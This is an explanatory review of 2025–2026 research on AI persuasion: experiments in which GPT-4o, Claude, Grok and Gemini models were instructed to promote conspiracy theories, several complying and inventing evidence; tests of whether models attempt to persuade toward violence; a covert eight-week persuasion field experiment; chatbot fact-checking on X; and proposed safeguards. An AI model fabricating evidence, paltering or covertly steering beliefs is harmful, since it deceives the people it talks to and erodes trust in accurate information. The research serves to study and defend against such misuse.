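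In Study 2, the team used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of bunking conversations, and belief rose by 11.9 points. One participant initially rated their belief at 49 for the chemtrails theory, which holds that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied invented evidence. The participant's rating rose to 99, and they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. The researchers then revealed the deception, and a second conversation corrected the false claims, including by explaining that the trails are condensation. The participant's final rating was 10.

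This case is far more extreme than usual. On average, the correction in Study 2 lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving people about 3 points below where they had begun. In Study 4, everyone had a corrective conversation, which reversed the effect of bunking but preserved that of debunking, so people were not just agreeing with whichever AI they had heard last. Still, these corrections came immediately, from a system that had access to the whole earlier conversation, and people misled outside a study would seldom get anything comparable.

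### The truth constraint and paltering

In Study 3, the researchers tested a simple safeguard by instructing the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments (a "truth constraint"). Bunking then raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9 percent of the bunking AI's claims false, compared with 22.8 percent in Study 2.

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of bunking conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, bunking retained 64 percent of its effect, or between 7 and 8 points. The conversations in which it did not therefore account for nearly half of the total reduction, and weaker arguments account for the rest. The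 comparison is limited because Study 3 was a separate experiment that the team did not preregister separately, and its participants were on average 11 years younger than those in Study 2, but the AI's behavior changed too much for these differences to explain it.

Even if every claim an AI makes is true, it can still palter, or mislead people by leaving out context. In arguing for chemtrails, it could truthfully say that aircraft sometimes release chemicals to make rain, but omit that this has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners. Costello and colleagues studied "bunking" conversations, in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory. In the quarter of these with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

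### Newer models, and what people would post

Study 4 tested four leading models of early 2026, all since superseded, with their normal safeguards and with permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Its claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
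| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it had been told to promote, and belief in the theory fell as a result. The other three models mostly complied, and their effects were larger than GPT-4o's. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini and was at least as persuasive, which again suggests that the persuasion does not depend on lies. GPT-5.2's behavior shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions. The results also show that the other models' safeguards did not cover these instructions, although all three came from large companies with misuse policies.

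Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. None of the posts were published. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Bunking had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Counting only conversations in which the AI did as instructed, debunking changed posts about three times as much as bunking did. Costello and colleagues give a ratio of 28 for all conversations, but much of that comes from GPT-5.2's refusal to bunk.

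Belief had moved about equally in both directions, so it can't explain the gap. The researchers think people are more careful in public because passing on something false can damage their reputation. That fits Rand's earlier finding that most people do not want to share falsehoods, and someone who has just spent ten minutes on whether a theory is true is almost certainly thinking about accuracy. Debunking even made people less willing to spread theories they still believed. However, the same caution might have made participants reluctant to tell researchers that they would post a conspiracy theory, and asking about a hypothetical post can't distinguish that from a real reluctance to share.

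### Whether models try to persuade people of harmful things

Researchers cannot ethically try to talk volunteers into terrorism, so on the most dangerous topics they test only whether a model will try to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025), which Rand co-wrote, defines an attempt as any content that appears meant to change or reinforce someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it works. The test covers 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder. The model being tested talks to a second LLM that plays a doubtful user, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The judge agreed with human raters 84 percent of the time.

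Nearly all of the 2025 models would argue for conspiracy theories, but they differed widely on the plainly harmful statements. OpenAI's o3 almost always declined, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30 percent of cases, and GPT-4o tried in most. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safeguards evidently worked much better against requests for help with a crime than against requests to persuade someone to commit one.

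Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now made almost no attempts to persuade on the plainly harmful statements, but they still argued for conspiracy theories at least 80 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Its compliance rate fell from about 90 percent to about 25 percent when the researchers let it reason for longer, so a single figure for a model can be misleading.

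None of these rates measures persuasion, because the only recipient was another LLM. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than its predecessor to attempt manipulation, but that there was no evidence it manipulated more effectively. Kowal and colleagues reply that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled in Google's data, which were too sparse to settle the question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, with conversations about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behavior.

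## Evidence from everyday use, and Rand's views on risks and benefits

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to spend several minutes discussing one subject with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Outside a study, people mostly open a chatbot to get something done, and they aren't paid to listen to its arguments. These experiments therefore measure how persuasive AI can be in an arranged conversation, rather than how much it persuades people in ordinary life.

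### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

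Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The open conversation showed that these people could change their minds on this issue, which makes the small covert effect much more informative. Kalla, a political scientist, concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through open persuasion.

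The conclusion is reasonable for covert persuasion, but the experiment covered only one economic policy. The total effect also depends on how often the topic arose and how well the arguments worked when it did. If the topic seldom arose, a chatbot that kept raising it might have a larger effect, though users would be more likely to notice. Even an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election if a company produced it across hundreds of millions of users.

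The experiment also did not test conversations that people seek out themselves. Someone who visits a debunking bot, or a voter who asks a chatbot about the candidates, has chosen something closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the November midterms that millions of Americans were using AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

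### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Kalla accepts that AI can persuade. In March, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that LLMs outperformed standard campaign ads in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The contest with champion debaters gives a better idea of where this ability comes from. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and three universities, the debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practiced against the AI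 that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. It had been answering in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on how much information it can supply, as the "levers" experiments had suggested, and might be smaller in spoken conversation.

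Another experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had previously raised funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. A change in donations is harder to dismiss than a change on a rating scale, although giving away part of an unexpected bonus is easier than giving away savings.

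The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, but it suggests that an AI would have to talk to people repeatedly to keep most of its influence. The researchers acknowledge that conversations averaging about 14 minutes are difficult to arrange outside a paid survey.

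### The missing real-world effects

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that making AI persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an established view is harder still. These obstacles limit beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

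In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, Republicans might have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

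Neither example is a good test of the experiments' findings. An AI-generated ad is not a conversation, and polling errors have many causes. OpenAI began publishing its reports in 2024, before the most persuasive models existed.

Campaign text messages are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns whose chatbots text voters, record their concerns and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used one. Tadepalli notes that in one campaign only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. If each of them had moved by 10 points, about the largest shift in Rand's election experiments, the average shift across everyone the campaign texted would have been 0.17 points.

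This calculation also shows why the lack of a visible national effect doesn't contradict the experiments, which estimate the effect on people who have the conversation. If few people have it, even a large effect on each of them won't be visible amid the ordinary variation in election results. Tadepalli is right that AI has not visibly swung elections, but we can't infer much from that about what would happen if many voters began consulting chatbots.

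### "@Grok is this true?"

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity, and ask it to check a post. For *@Grok Is This True?*, a working paper that Rand announced in February 2026, Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025. The requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

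People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had done in earlier research.

The bots were only moderately accurate. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 percent of the time, so the bots were closer to human performance than their scores alone suggest. Versions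 of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly below the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Much of the problem may therefore come from how the company set up the public bot rather than from the model's abilities.

Breaking news is probably harder to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes people turning to Grok while old war videos and AI-generated footage of fake strikes flooded the site. That fits the errors about recent events in the Kirk experiment.

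Renault and colleagues then ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans on how people react to the answers. Reading the AI's fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. In politics, it may matter more which AI the messenger is than whether it is an AI at all, which the earlier labeling experiments tested.

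Grok may also be replacing Community Notes, X's program that lets users write and rate corrections to posts. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how participation in the program would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed, and Renault and colleagues, who saw a similar decline, do not claim that Grok caused it. But if Grok did cause the decline, comparing its answers with no fact-check at all would overstate its benefit.

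### Rand on the benefits

After moving to Cornell, Rand told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview republished by To Vima, that conspiracy theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence" because most are implausible and the truth makes more sense once people hear it. His example was the claim that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel beams, so the September 11 attacks must have been an inside job. The steel did not have to melt, since it loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, and the fires burned that hot for over an hour.

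Few people could give that answer at the dinner table and then answer the next objection too. Rand therefore suggests using debunkbot.com, a free, nonprofit site, to prepare for the conversation, or having the believer talk to the bot directly. He adds that condescension makes people less willing to talk to a human expert.

His own bunking experiments qualify this optimism, since invented evidence moved people too. The benefit depends on the AI supplying the real thing.

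Rand and his co-authors have also looked for ways to reach people who would never visit such a site. In their 2024 *Science* paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed that search engines answer queries about conspiracy theories with accurate summaries tailored to the query, and that AI accounts reply to people who share false claims on social media. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that his team had built bots on the social network Bluesky that evaluate a post when someone tags them, and that versions for X and Facebook were coming. Everyone who opens the comments can see a bot's reply.

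This partly solves the problem of attention, but it changes the treatment. Most people who see the reply have not told the bot why they believe the claim, so for them it is closer to a standard fact-check than to a debunking dialogue. The experiment by Renault and colleagues suggests that such replies do some good, but the 20 percent reduction from the 2024 study is not the right estimate of their effect.

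### Rand on the risks

Rand's public warnings about politics mostly began with the two December 2025 papers. He told 404 Media that the public worries a great deal about AI and elections, whereas political scientists tend to think opinions are very hard to change, and he contrasted his results with the political scientists' view. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a republished Cornell release, he warned that the bots' claims are not always accurate and that even accurate ones "can still mislead by omission". He had also explained to Scientific American why a bot that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of good ones. In February 2026, he discussed both voter persuasion and debunking on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

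Rand is moderately positive about commercial chatbots. In the Wall Street Journal interview, he said that most evaluations he had seen found their information "pretty good". But companies also train them to give answers that users like, and he thinks it is unclear how often a chatbot will correct someone instead of flattering them. He also warned that someone could instruct a model not to be accurate or neutral.

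Audiences may not notice when that happens. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Asking users to be careful will not be enough if they can't tell when claims are likely to be inaccurate.

### Remedies

Rand and his co-authors' proposals mostly concern how companies design their models. In July 2026, Costello and colleagues concluded that people are not inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads than to one that informs, but that "the right guardrails" can favor accurate beliefs. Their evidence was the truth constraint and GPT-5.2's frequent refusal to promote conspiracy theories. Accuracy rules still allow paltering (misleading people with true statements), so a developer would also have to test whether people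 end up with accurate beliefs.

Outsiders can do some of this testing. For example, Rand and the research organization FAR.AI compared how readily different companies' models try to persuade people of harmful things. Regulators could use results like these instead of relying on companies' promises, though the tests have to keep up with new models.

Warnings might help users as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before a conversation of at least three exchanges with a persuasive LLM. In one experiment, another group also learned the motives of the LLM they would talk to. The warnings gave some protection. This fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that an AI label alone did not reduce a chatbot's effect, while showing people the chatbot's instructions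 roughly halved it.

Such disclosure may weaken debunking less. In *Just the facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them weakened the debunking effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. If this holds up, disclosure would hinder covert campaigns more than honest corrections. However, the two disclosures were quite different, because the British participants could read an order to hide the chatbot's aim, which would make almost anyone suspicious.

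### Who decides what is true

Even when a model is designed for accuracy, someone has to decide what counts as accurate. Critics can reasonably object that no company or government should have that power over a system that changes minds, even if the system starts by correcting obvious falsehoods. People who come to trust it about the moon landings may also trust it about taxes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not remove the danger, because the companies supplying the models could still choose which positions the models will argue for.

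Distrust limits both this persuasive power and its benefits. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversations were less effective at correcting the misconception when participants had reason to think the model was politically biased. Politicians who attack a chatbot's neutrality could therefore weaken its corrections even if the attack is unfair.

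Rand accepts much of the objection when he warns that people can instruct a model to mislead. In his debunking work, he responds by having the AI give reasons and evidence that a person can dispute or look up. A debunking dialogue does not delete anything or stop anyone from speaking, so it gives its operator less power than censorship would. But most users will not check 20 claims, and checking them would not reveal what the AI left out.

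The Grok study offers a more independent safeguard because outside researchers compared rival bots with each other and with human fact-checkers. Such comparisons can expose a model that strays far from the evidence. They work less well on contested political posts, where professional fact-checkers agreed only 64 percent of the time, and a company could bias its model slightly without the comparisons revealing it.
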